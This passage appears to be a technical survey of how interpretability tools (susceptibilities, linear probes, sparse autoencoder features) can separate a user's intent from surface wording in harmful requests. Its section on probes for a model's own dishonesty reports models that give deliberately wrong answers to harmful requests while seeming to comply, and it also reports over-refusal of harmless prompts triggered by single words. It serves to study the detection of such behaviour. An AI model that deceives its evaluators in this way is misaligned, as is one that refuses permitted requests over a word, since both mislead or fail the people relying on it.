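By the quotient rule, the derivative of *N/Z* is *N′/Z* − (*N/Z*)·(*Z′/Z*). Since *N/Z* is ⟨φ⟩ at *h* = 0, this comes to −*nβ*·(⟨φ·Δ*L*⟩ − ⟨φ⟩·⟨Δ*L*⟩), and the bracket is the covariance of φ and Δ*L*. Dividing by *nβ* gives

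χ = −Cov[φ, Δ*L*].

Every average on the right uses the posterior before the shift, so researchers can predict the response to new data from the trained model alone.

To find the response to a single example, let *q′* consist of one token *y* in one context *x*. Then Δ*L* is the loss ℓ on that token minus the average loss, and the per-token susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − *L*].

The formula subtracts *L* because making one example more common makes all the others slightly rarer. The subtraction also makes the susceptibilities average to zero over the training data.

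Take four equally likely samples from the local posterior:

| Sample | φ | ℓ − *L* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The covariance is 0.25 − 2.5 × 0 = 0.25, so χ = −0.25. Upweighting the example lowers the observable because it makes samples that predict the example well more probable, and those samples have low φ. A shift with *nβh* = 1 multiplies the samples' probabilities by about 1.35, 1.11, 0.90 and 0.74 before normalisation. The average of φ drops from 2.5 to 2.253, a change of −0.247, close to the predicted −0.25. With *nβh* = 10, the formula predicts a change of −2.5, which would take the average to zero, below every sampled value. The actual change is −1.34. A susceptibility is a first-order estimate, so it is unreliable for large changes in the data.

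When φ is the loss of an attention head, a negative susceptibility means that disturbances of the head that make the model worse overall also make this token less likely, as one would expect if the head helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility means that such disturbances make the token more likely, as if the head normally lowered its probability. Baker and colleagues call the two cases expression and suppression. They apply these terms after subtracting each head's average, so the sign is relative to the other tokens in the sample.

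The susceptibility to a whole dataset is the average of the susceptibilities to its examples, so it is affected by any correlation between cue and intent. In the earlier table of 1,000 requests, 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones contain an alarming word. Suppose that a harmful aim adds *a* to a request's susceptibility and a harmless one subtracts *a*, and that the word adds *c* when present and subtracts *c* when absent. The average is then *a* + 0.8*c* for the harmful requests and −*a* − 0.8*c* for the harmless ones, a difference of 2*a* + 1.6*c*. This difference could be large almost entirely because of the word. With equal numbers of requests in the table's four cells, the word's contribution cancels. Balanced sets and conflict cases are therefore as necessary for susceptibilities as for probes.

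### Sampling the weights

Researchers cannot compute averages over the local posterior of a real network exactly, so they draw samples from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at the trained weights, each step is

*w* ← *w* − (ε/2)·[*nβ*·∇*L(w)* + γ·(*w − w₀*)] + noise,

where ε is the step size, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, and the noise is random with variance ε. The gradient pulls the weights towards low loss and the γ term pulls them back towards the trained model, while the noise keeps them moving. At intervals the researchers record the observable and the loss on every token of interest, then compute the covariance across the recorded samples. For a component, they run a chain in which only its weights move, plus a separate chain with all weights free, which supplies the baseline for the tokens' losses.

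A covariance estimated from few samples is noisy. For per-token susceptibilities, Baker and colleagues ran four chains and recorded 100 samples from each. With 400 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated quantities would typically be off by about 0.05. The real error is larger because SGLD samples are not independent: each starts from the one before.

The cost grows with the number of components, because each needs its own chain. Baker and colleagues estimate it as

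*m·C·(T + kF)*,

where *m* is the number of components, *C* is the number of samples (around 100), *T* is the time for a training step, *k* is the number of datasets and *F* is the time for one run of the model without training. With 384 heads, 100 samples and 13 datasets, that is 38,400 training steps and about 500,000 further runs. They put the bill for all 384 heads at about $2,000 for Pythia 410M and $5,000 for Pythia 1.4B, for one saved version of each model. Per-token susceptibilities for four training runs of a model with only 3 million weights took about 800 GPU-hours. A probe is much cheaper, since it needs one run of the model per labelled text.

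### The response matrix and its sensitivity to settings

Researchers collect the estimates in a response matrix with one row per token and one column per component. Each row, called a susceptibility vector, describes how the model's components would respond if that token became more common in its context. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed a matrix with 780,000 rows and 32 columns for the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million weights.

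The raw columns are not comparable because the estimator leaves out a scale factor that differs between components. Elliott and Murfet show that dividing each column by its standard deviation removes this factor exactly, but the division also discards real differences in how strongly components respond. Gordon and colleagues then subtract each row's average, which removes the response that all components share. That shared response can be most of the signal. In the 3-million-weight model, the first principal component, the direction along which the rows vary most, was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95% of the variance in the lower layer and 99% in the upper one. The differences between heads' responses lie in the small remainder, where sampling noise matters most.

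Baker and colleagues call the quality of the sampling their main limitation and write that the effect of SGLD's settings on the estimates "remains poorly understood". They used *nβ* = 30 on their small model, while Gordon and colleagues used 3 on Pythia models of up to 160 million weights and 10 on larger ones, along with a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight. Theory is of limited help in choosing the settings. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that estimates from a finite dataset approach the true susceptibilities, but only in the limit where *nβ* grows without bound while β shrinks to zero. The theory also assumes that the trained weights are a local minimum of the loss, but real training usually stops short of one. Even with perfect sampling, the size of a susceptibility depends on how far *q′* is from *q*, so Baker and colleagues advise against reading much into comparisons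 of size across different data shifts.

Gordon and colleagues ran a control to check whether the loss affects the result, and so whether the local posterior is needed. They set *nβ* to zero, which removes the gradient from SGLD and leaves Gaussian noise around the trained weights. When they recomputed the susceptibilities for the same tokens, the results changed considerably. The first principal component explained 87% of the variance, against 71% with the local posterior, so the model's components responded more alike and the vectors contained less information to tell tokens apart. The correlation between the two versions was low to moderate for individual model components.

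The local posterior also separated opening double quotation marks from closing ones, while the Gaussian noise control mixed them together. Since the character is identical in both uses, the local posterior captured something about the token's role that the noise did not. A role in punctuation is very different from a user's aim, though, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear measure of how good a grouping is. Their control is good evidence that the loss matters, and it also shows how much the output can change with the researcher's choice of *nβ*.

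### What susceptibilities have in common with influence functions

An influence function estimates how a quantity, such as the loss on a test question, would change if one training example had more weight. The classical formula is

−∇φᵀ·*H*⁻¹·∇Δ*L*,

where ∇φ and ∇Δ*L* are the slopes of the observable and of the change in loss at the trained weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *L*, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Elliott and Murfet show that if the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction, the susceptibility equals this expression divided by *nβ*, plus an error that shrinks with the square of *nβ*.

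Each direction contributes the product of the two slopes divided by the curvature. If both slopes are 1, a direction with curvature 0.1 contributes 10 and one with curvature 10 contributes 0.1. Flat directions, in which the weights can move without raising the overall loss much, therefore contribute the most. A large susceptibility may reflect how easily the model could change its prediction as much as it reflects what the text means.

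Neural networks usually have directions with no curvature. *H* then has no inverse and the classical formula breaks down, but researchers can still estimate a covariance. Susceptibilities for components also differ from classical influence functions because the component observable *L(w) − L(w₀)* is at its minimum at the trained weights, where its slope is zero and the classical formula gives zero. The measured response comes from higher-order terms, which involve how the curvature changes as the weights move.

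A Bayesian influence function keeps the covariance but uses the loss on a single text, the query, as the observable. For a training example *i* and a query *j*, it is −β·Cov[ℓ*ⱼ*, ℓ*ᵢ*] under the posterior for the actual training set. This equals the derivative of the expected loss on the query with respect to the weight on the training example. Elliott and Murfet point out that the equality is exact for any shape of loss, although the sampling is still approximate. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight lowers the expected loss on the query. Bayesian influence functions relate texts to other texts, while the structural susceptibilities of Baker and colleagues relate texts to parts of the model.

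Researchers can bring an intent into the calculation through their choice of observables. They could use the loss on correct answers to conflict cases as one observable and the loss on correct answers to ordinary cases as another. A training example that would lower the loss on ordinary cases but raise it on conflict cases is probably teaching the model the cue. As with a probe, the result depends on the labels and on which cues the conflict cases cover. *Patterning* (2026) runs the calculation backwards, solving for a change in the data that should produce a desired change in the observables.

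A per-token susceptibility is calculated from the losses of hundreds of slightly altered models, not read from an activation. Unlike a probe's score, it requires a specified next token as well as a context. A model could represent a user's aim clearly in its activations and still have a small susceptibility to the request, for instance if the aim has little effect on the tokens in question. A susceptibility also doesn't measure how much a head contributes to a prediction in the unaltered model. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between per-token susceptibilities and the change in loss after ablating a head (switching it off). As for the three claims about intent, a susceptibility provides no direct evidence that an intent is decodable, and it bears on whether a model uses the intent only as a prediction about retraining.

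### Modes, and what it means to follow for similar reasons

Gordon and colleagues offer a theory of why susceptibility vectors might group tokens by something deeper than their spelling. They treat language as a table with a column for each context and a row for each possible next token. Each cell holds the probability of that token after that context. The standard technique of singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of patterns, which they call modes. Each mode has a strength and assigns a number to each context and each next token.

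Their toy example has three equally common contexts that all end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows A, a newline always follows B, and either may follow C. If the two are equally likely after C, the table has two modes. The shared mode, with strength 0.71, gives all three contexts the same number and both continuations the same number. The contrast mode, with strength 0.58, gives opposite numbers to A and B, and to the capitalised word and the newline. It gives zero to C, which favours neither continuation.

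For a context *x* and next token *y*, the propensity *s*(*j,k*) is the number that mode *j* gives to the context times the number that mode *k* gives to the token. Gordon and colleagues prove that the susceptibility vector of the pair is

χ(*x,y*) = Σ *s*(*j,k*)·χ(*j,k*) − constant,

where the sum runs over all pairs of modes and χ(*j,k*) is the model's response to a pair of modes. The propensities depend only on the data, and the responses χ(*j,k*) do not depend on which token is under study. Two tokens follow their contexts "for similar reasons" if their propensities are similar, and the formula then puts their susceptibility vectors close together.

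Two susceptibility vectors can be close even when the reasons behind them differ. Gordon and colleagues note that this can happen because the model has not learned the mode that distinguishes them. Different mixtures of modes can also produce the same vector. The smallest Pythia model has only 32 components to represent its response to a vast number of mode pairs, which means that many different sets of reasons must produce the same 32 numbers.

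Reading a group of tokens as the sign of a single mode takes further premises. The context should match few context patterns, the token should match few token patterns, and the diagonal propensities, those with *j = k*, should outweigh the rest. The toy example does not meet the last of these:

| Pair | *s*(1,1) | *s*(2,2) | *s*(1,2) | *s*(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word after A | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
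| Newline after B | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| Capitalised word after C | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The diagonal propensities are identical for a capitalised word after A and a newline after B, since in each case the context and the token lie on the same side of the contrast. Only the off-diagonal propensities separate the two, and they are just as large. If the diagonal ones dominated, the theory would place these opposite continuations together. Likewise, if A is a harmful request and B is a harmless one, refusing A and answering B would have the same diagonal propensities, because both follow the contrast between harmful and harmless.

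### When similar reasons would mean a shared intent

An intent can shape the modes only if it affects what comes next in the text. The definitions imply that any mode of nonzero strength gives each context a number that depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that follow it. If two requests have different aims but the same next-token probabilities, every such mode gives them the same number. This is likely in the middle of a request, where the next word often depends on grammar. A 50-token request has up to 50 susceptibility vectors, one for each token in its context, and the user's aim may strongly influence only a few of those tokens.

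The intent must also affect the next token separately from the cue. Suppose that, in the training data, refusals follow 90% of harmful requests with an alarming word and 50% of those without one, but 50% of harmless requests with an alarming word and 10% of those without one. Harmful requests without an alarming word and harmless requests with one are then equally likely to be refused. If a refusal and an answer are the only possible continuations, these two kinds of request have the same values on the modes, despite their opposite intents. If refusals depended on intent alone, the modes would group the requests by intent, whatever their wording. Susceptibilities, much like a probe's weights, could therefore reflect intent or vocabulary, depending on how strongly the continuations in the training text depend on each.

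Susceptibilities can separate intent from a surface cue only if the model has learned the relevant mode and its components respond differently to that mode and to the cue. If the heads respond to a harmful aim in the same proportions as they respond to violent vocabulary, the two susceptibility vectors will point in the same direction, even if the two are distinct in the data. Choosing more or different components could help, but each one adds to the compute needed for sampling.

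Modes describe the training text, so they can capture the intent of its writers and of the users who appear in it, as far as that intent affects the wording. The model's own intent is not a property of that text, so a strong response to a mode for deceptive prose would not show that the model is trying to deceive anyone. Strong activation of an SAE feature for deception would not show this either.

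Nobody can check these premises directly on a real language, because computing its modes would require the true probability of every token after every context. Gordon and colleagues take the clusters of susceptibility vectors they found in Pythia as signs of strong modes, and infer the reason behind each cluster by reading its examples. This has the same weakness as labelling an SAE feature from the texts that activate it.

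## Probes tested with wording and intent pulled apart

Probes are easier to test than the modes of a real language, which nobody can compute. Researchers can change a text's wording while keeping its intent, or change its intent while keeping most of the wording, and see which edit changes the probe's score. In experiments on harmful requests, the score has mostly depended on the wording or the format. Probes for some other properties have done better, but those properties are less closely related to intent.

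### Harmless requests in a familiar format

*False Sense of Security* trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts in collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench from ordinary instructions in the Alpaca and Dolly collections. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Across three models and four malicious collections, the probes classified at least 98.6% of the original test prompts correctly, but they also flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless rewritten prompts as malicious.

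Most of these errors disappeared when GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts to break up phrasing that the malicious ones still shared. Alarming words are an unlikely explanation, because the cleaning was supposed to remove them. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench.

| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
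| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The recovery on reworded harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because other probes in the same study tended to classify unfamiliar text as harmless. They classified 79 to 95% of new ordinary instructions correctly but flagged at most 43% of the prompts in new malicious collections. A probe with that tendency would score well on reworded harmless prompts regardless of what it had learned. A fairer test would also reword the harmful prompts and check that the probe still flags them.

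The researchers also report false alarms on 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, such as the one about killing a Python process, and attribute them to trigger words. But the cleaned prompts, which should contain no such words, produced at least as many false alarms. Without plain questions in XSTest's format for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the trigger words contribute to the false alarms.

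A text-only classifier that counts words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100% on the familiar data, usually above 95%. The probes may not rely on word counts too, but the familiar data could not have shown whether they did. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the original prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so the information was probably available to them, although the words alone would often have been enough to answer correctly. The more likely cause is the probes' training data. Every AdvBench prompt was harmful and every Alpaca prompt was treated as harmless, so nothing in the data favoured learning the user's aim over learning the format.

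### Harmfulness directions in OLMo

Maruyama and Pace reworded harmful prompts in an exploratory report on OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints (saved versions) from throughout its training. They posted the report on the forum LessWrong, where it has an automated rejection notice, so its results call for some caution. At each of 39 checkpoints, they built a difference-of-means probe for each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violation, by subtracting the average activation of Alpaca prompts from that of harmful prompts. They used 1,000 training prompts for each kind of harm. They used layer 15 throughout because it gave the best AUROC in the finished model.

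On held-out prompts from the same collections, the AUROC was about 0.9 or higher even at the earliest checkpoints, which are close to random initialisation. A network at that stage cannot represent what a user wants, but it does give each word its own vector. If harmful prompts use some words more often than harmless ones, the average activations of the two groups will therefore differ.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary and the same meaning. The AUROC from early in training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. As training continued, the AUROC on the rewritten prompts rose unevenly, and it was high again after the final stages, which train the model to follow instructions. Much of the early score therefore came from shared words. The later activations contain something that doesn't depend on the exact vocabulary, but it may be the topic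 rather than the user's intent. A trained model gives "kill" and "murder" similar activations, so a direction learned from one word will respond to the other whether or not the user means any harm.

They also tested their directions on the cleaned prompts from *False Sense of Security*, comparing harmful originals with their cleaned versions. The AUROC started near chance, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and rose fairly steadily with training. This is compatible with the finding that probes flag most cleaned prompts, because AUROC measures how well the scores rank the two groups, while flagging depends on a threshold. Suppose the harmful originals all score 9, the cleaned prompts all score 6, and the threshold is 2 because that best separates malicious prompts from Alpaca. The AUROC is then 1, but the probe wrongly flags every cleaned prompt. A direction can respond to harmful content and still respond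 so strongly to format that the threshold doesn't separate harmful prompts from cleaned ones.

When they used the reworded harmless prompts instead of the cleaned ones, the AUROC at early checkpoints went up again. They attribute the increase to a new difference in phrasing that the rewording introduced between the harmful and harmless prompts, which can easily happen when an edit removes another cue.

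### Tracing a probe's score back to words

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced probe scores back through the model instead of editing the input. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce a layer's computation rather than its activations. This let them list the features that raised or lowered a probe's score on a given text.

The toxicity probe for Gemma 2 2B used paired texts that should have kept keywords from predicting the label, but two first-layer features carried most of the traceable signal. One was active on insults to a person's intelligence or sanity, the other on strong expletives and slurs. This may be acceptable in a toxicity detector, since a slur is part of what makes a text toxic, but the detector could also react to a slur quoted in a harassment report.

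Their other probes also relied partly on properties of the data. The most informative feature for sentiment was active almost equally on positive and negative film reviews. A feature for multi-step reasoning responded to questions that offer two alternatives, such as whether a style is formal or casual. A feature for false statements responded to place names, probably because many false statements in that dataset put a city in the wrong country. Palit and colleagues note that transcoders can miss or merge features, so their traces may leave out information the probe uses.

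Wording and intent can also conflict in ordinary text. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes on four small models to find social media posts that express self-harm. On one collection of 400 posts, the best AUROC for each model was between 0.70 and 0.82. The probes tended to miss posts with figurative language and to flag mental health advocacy and descriptions of somebody else's crisis, which use the vocabulary of distress but do not express the writer's own. One would expect these errors from a probe that relies on vocabulary, but without a text-only classifier for comparison, it is unclear whether the probes did better than counting words.

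### A control that removes the answer

Controls can also be too strict. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for the kind of reasoning a problem requires: deduction, induction or abduction (finding the best explanation). They took 250 problems of each kind, using a different benchmark for each. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was right every time. They then used ridge regression to predict each activation from the problem's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted this prediction, a new probe scored about 33.5%, which is chance level for three classes. Because each kind of reasoning had its own benchmark, the subtraction could also have removed information about the reasoning itself.

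Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation. However, each kind of problem (deductive, inductive and abductive) came from its own single benchmark, so the benchmark always identifies the kind of reasoning. Suppose the three kinds have average values of 2, 5 and 11 along some direction. A regression with the benchmark as input will predict about 2, 5 and 11, and subtracting these predictions leaves an average near 0 for each kind. A linear probe then has almost no difference between the kinds to detect, even if the model represents the kind of reasoning perfectly.

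They concede that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave for future work a milder version that subtracts only the effects of option count and length. A more informative test compared only the two benchmarks with four answer options. The probe remained nearly perfect, so option count cannot be the whole explanation. Vocabulary, subject matter and the kind of reasoning could still explain the result, and separating them would require a dataset with problems of all three kinds written in one format.

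### Misleading queries

Choo and colleagues varied the cue and the property separately. They labeled each request by the capabilities it needs rather than by harm. Source records whether the request needs outside information, Transformation whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and World Effect whether it changes anything in the world. Choo and colleagues trained a probe for each label on 1,600 queries. Half of these came from sets of eight queries about a single scenario, one for each combination of labels, which weakens the link between subject matter and label.

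For the conflict cases, they collected 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer on one label. One query mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like a reason to look up live inventory, but the query already gives the number of cables it asks about. They compared the probes with three text-only classifiers. The bag of words uses counts of words and two-word phrases, the n-gram classifier adds short character strings, and E5 is a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector. In the table, each single-label column covers only the queries that mislead on that label, and "all three" means every label must be right.

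| Method | Main test, all three | Misleading, all three | Source | Transformation | World Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B probe | 94.02% | 60.45% | 72.73% | 67.14% | 97.26% |
| Bag of words | 83.26% | 38.64% | 61.04% | 44.29% | 79.45% |
| N-gram | 85.98% | 35.91% | 64.94% | 44.29% | 76.71% |
| E5 | 84.13% | 37.27% | 55.84% | 55.71% | 75.34% |

The probe's lead over the bag-of-words classifier grew from 11 points on the main test to 22 on the misleading queries. With 220 queries, the margin of error on the probe's score is about 6.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Probes on three other models scored between 58 and 62%. The activations therefore contain information about these capabilities that the text-only classifiers do not extract. Still, the misleading wording lowered the Llama probe's score by 34 points, and the probe was right on only two-thirds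 of the Transformation queries, where guessing would be right half the time.

The probe did best on World Effect, where the label depends on the literal verb and not on the user's further aim. Choo and colleagues' test design may also favour the probes. GPT-5 wrote the queries, and as part of the screening, Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended answers. Queries that pass this screening are ones a language model can interpret, which could give a language model's activations an advantage over word counts.

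For harmful requests, the nearest equivalent is the XSTest comparison in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, where the probes also beat a text-only classifier. This suggests that not every harmfulness probe fails in the way *False Sense of Security* reports.

Choo and colleagues also asked the models for the labels directly, with four worked examples in the prompt. On the main test, Llama got all three labels right for 68% of queries, compared with 94% for the probe. For harmfulness, by contrast, models answered correctly when asked, while probes failed on new data. This is probably because chat models have had plenty of training on what counts as harmful, but had only four examples of an unfamiliar labelling scheme that the probe had learned from 1,600. The gap in accuracy between a probe and a model's own answers is therefore a poor measure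 of what the model represents.

### Probes for the model's own dishonesty

To study a model's own intent, researchers usually have to instruct it to deceive, and that instruction is itself a surface cue. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines models that respond to harmful requests with answers that look harmful but are deliberately wrong. The researchers trained dishonesty probes on pairs in which a model states the same true fact in the same words, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to be dishonest. The activations on the fact can still carry traces of the instruction.

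Their best control uses EvilMath, a set of school mathematics problems rewritten to be about harmful topics. They selected problems that a model could solve in a harmless version, then gave it the harmful version with a system prompt telling it to answer harmful questions with plausible falsehoods. Sometimes the model ignored the prompt and answered correctly, and sometimes it gave a wrong answer. The probe had to tell these two groups apart. Both groups have harmful topics and the same system prompt, so the probe could not succeed by detecting either one. Some of the wrong answers may be honest mistakes, however, since a disturbing rewrite and a long system prompt could make a problem harder.

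The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of deceptive answers a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. They also had GPT-5 judge, from each model's written reasoning and answer, whether the model was deceiving the user.

| Model | Probe F1 | GPT-5 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Nemotron-32B | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.73 | 0.74 |
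| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The probe scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each model, but a more important problem is that GPT-5 did about as well from the text alone. The tested models often write out their plan to deceive, and the probe averages its score over the reasoning as well as the answer, so it may be detecting the words of the plan. The researchers report that the probes collapse on models whose written reasoning does not reflect what they do. This fits that explanation, but it is also possible that those models represent dishonesty differently.

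To rule out the possibility that the probe was responding to the instruction, they fine-tuned QwQ-32B to answer harmful mathematics problems wrongly without a system prompt. The probe still distinguished the model's deceptive answers from its honest ones. By Smith and colleagues' standard, though, this may be a trained habit rather than strategic deception.

The probes also flagged more than 99% of faked answers to ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, and under 5% of answers to the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval. But the two sets differ in topic, so a detector of harmful subject matter could have done just as well. A further experiment with Qwen3-32B kept the topic fixed by running an automated attack on 50 ClearHarm requests under two system prompts. When the system prompt instructed the model to fake harmful outputs, the probe flagged 96% of the seemingly harmful ones. Under an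 ordinary safety prompt, it classified the answers that complied with the request as honest. Because the system prompts differed, the probe could again have been detecting the instruction.

Topic and instruction are therefore unlikely to explain all of these results. Response length and format might contribute, because a model that plans a wrong answer may write a longer response than a model that simply solves the problem. The controls also do not settle the dispute about role-play. On EvilMath, both groups of answers follow the same prompt, so the prompt's wording cannot distinguish them, but a model that obeys an instruction to write convincing fakes may be playing a part rather than trying to mislead anyone.

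### Refusals as labels

A model's refusals are an imperfect substitute for labels of the user's aim, because models also refuse harmless requests, often over a single word. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that has no association with harm. Across eight models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. The user's aim stayed the same, so the difference is due to the word. They chose the words most likely to matter, so a typical word has less influence.

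They also appended alarming words to harmless prompts that one Qwen model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, which suggests the word changed how the model interpreted the user's intent.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how such reactions arise. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model that had no safety training to refuse harmful requests, with some harmless requests mixed in. They then removed the harmful part of each training request, leaving harmless steps such as creating a video and phrases such as "can you help me". The model refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests before the fine-tuning and 71% afterwards. It refused 45% of paraphrases that kept only the general idea.

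Part of this was a general readiness to refuse. When the harmless requests in the training mix came from Alpaca, the model refused 96% of ordinary school mathematics problems. With 248 harmless requests built from the cleaned ones instead, it refused only 1% of the mathematics problems, but it complied with 8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 1.4%. The 248 requests work like conflict cases in the training data because they pair the phrasing of harmful requests with harmless aims.

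Neither group trained a probe on refusal labels, but the earlier example shows what to expect. Of its 1,000 requests, half are harmful and 90% have wording that matches the aim. Suppose the model refuses all 450 harmful requests with an alarming word, 30 of the 50 harmful ones without it, 20 of the 50 harmless ones with it, and none of the rest. The presence or absence of the word matches the user's aim in 900 requests and the model's decision to refuse or comply in 940, so the cue predicts refusal labels better than it predicts labels based on aim. A probe that predicted every refusal perfectly would still be wrong about the user's aim in 40 of the 100 requests where wording and aim conflict.

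### What a text-only baseline and a conflict set each rule out

If a text-only classifier does as well as the probe, the test does not show whether the probe relies on wording alone or detects something more. If the probe does better, it must be using something this classifier misses, but that may still be superficial. For example, a bag-of-words classifier ignores most word order, so a probe could beat it by recognising a sentence pattern.

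How strong a probe's baseline should be depends on whether the probe is meant to detect the user's intent or the model's own. A model can learn about a user's intent only from the text it is given, so a good enough reader of the same text could match any probe, and a tie wouldn't show whether the probe relies on surface cues. A simple baseline is more useful in that case because it captures little besides those cues. For the model's own intent, a strong reader is the better comparison, since the activations could contain a plan that the text does not reveal. On EvilMath, the probes showed no clear advantage over GPT-5 as the reader.

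If a probe passes a conflict set, it doesn't rely entirely on the cue that the set reverses, but it may still rely on other cues. The format is misleading in the cleaned prompts of *False Sense of Security*, and the vocabulary is misleading in XSTest's harmless questions, so a probe would have to pass both tests to rule out complete reliance on either cue.

Running the text-only baseline on the conflict set shows whether the cue really misleads. On the queries from Choo and colleagues meant to mislead on Transformation, the bag-of-words baseline scored 44%, slightly worse than guessing, so the wording was misleading more often than not. On those meant to mislead on World Effect, it scored 79%. Word counts were still enough to get most of those answers right, so the probe's 97% there is much less impressive than it appears.

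## Sparse autoencoder features tested with wording and intent pulled apart

Researchers can test an SAE feature much as they test a probe. They can add a cue to a text that lacks the property in question, or change the wording while keeping the property, and measure how the feature's activation changes. The most thorough experiments of this kind concern reasoning, and they show that a feature can appear to track reasoning but still depend on wording. There is less evidence on features for harmful answers or for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

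### Inserting cue words into unrelated text

Ma and colleagues require three things of a genuine reasoning feature. It should be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It should stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, such as "therefore". Its activation should hardly change when a paraphrase keeps the reasoning but alters the vocabulary and style. They chose their candidate features by Cohen's *d*, which checks only the first requirement.

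Their reasoning texts came from two collections, one of 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with worked reasoning and one of 6,000 questions on many subjects. The other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They cut every text to 64 tokens and worked mainly with two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. This gave 14 combinations of model, layer and collection, each with its own 100 candidate features. In the Gemma 3 models, the candidate lists from the two collections shared only 11 to 32 features, although a feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both.

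For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They then inserted three of these tokens into passages from the Pile, either at the start, scattered through the text or in place of random words. Other versions inserted two- or three-token phrases, or a token along with the words that usually come before it. They compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, and classified each feature by its largest response to any of the eight versions. They later repeated the test on other models, including two from the older Gemma 2 family.

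| Class | Cohen's *d* after insertion | Main models | Gemma 2 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% | 1–8% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 4–18% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 29–36% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | 10–55% | 44–57% |

Ma and colleagues combine the first three classes and report that 45 to 90% of the candidates in the main models respond to inserted tokens. However, the threshold for the weakest of these classes is low. If activations in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.2 means that a passage with insertions scores above one without them only 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a *d* of 0.8. Counting only medium and large effects gives 29 to 75% in the main models and 8 to 20% in Gemma 2. How much features depend on single tokens therefore varies widely between models and their SAEs.

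In the main models, inserting a few tokens often had as large an effect as real reasoning. In 8 of the 14 combinations, the average effect of insertion on the candidate features was larger than the average difference between reasoning and other text that was used to select them. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of insertion because it uses the most effective version for each feature. At one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model, insertion raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so the insertions did not fully reproduce the usual response.

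The test shows that a cue is enough to raise a feature's activation, but the feature may also respond to other things. For example, a feature that was active both on the word "therefore" and on deductions without it would count as token-driven. It would fail the second requirement and detect reasoning poorly in text that uses the word loosely, but its activation would still contain some information about reasoning.

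### Searching for counterexamples

The context-dependent features could still be responding to a sentence pattern or style that three inserted tokens do not reproduce. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and several texts that activated it. Gemini described what the feature seemed to respond to, then tried to write two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that matched the description, and paraphrases of the reasoning texts that kept their content but changed their form.

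They tested each attempt on the model under study. For a feature whose highest activation on the reasoning texts was 200, a text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it pushed the activation above 100, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 10. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

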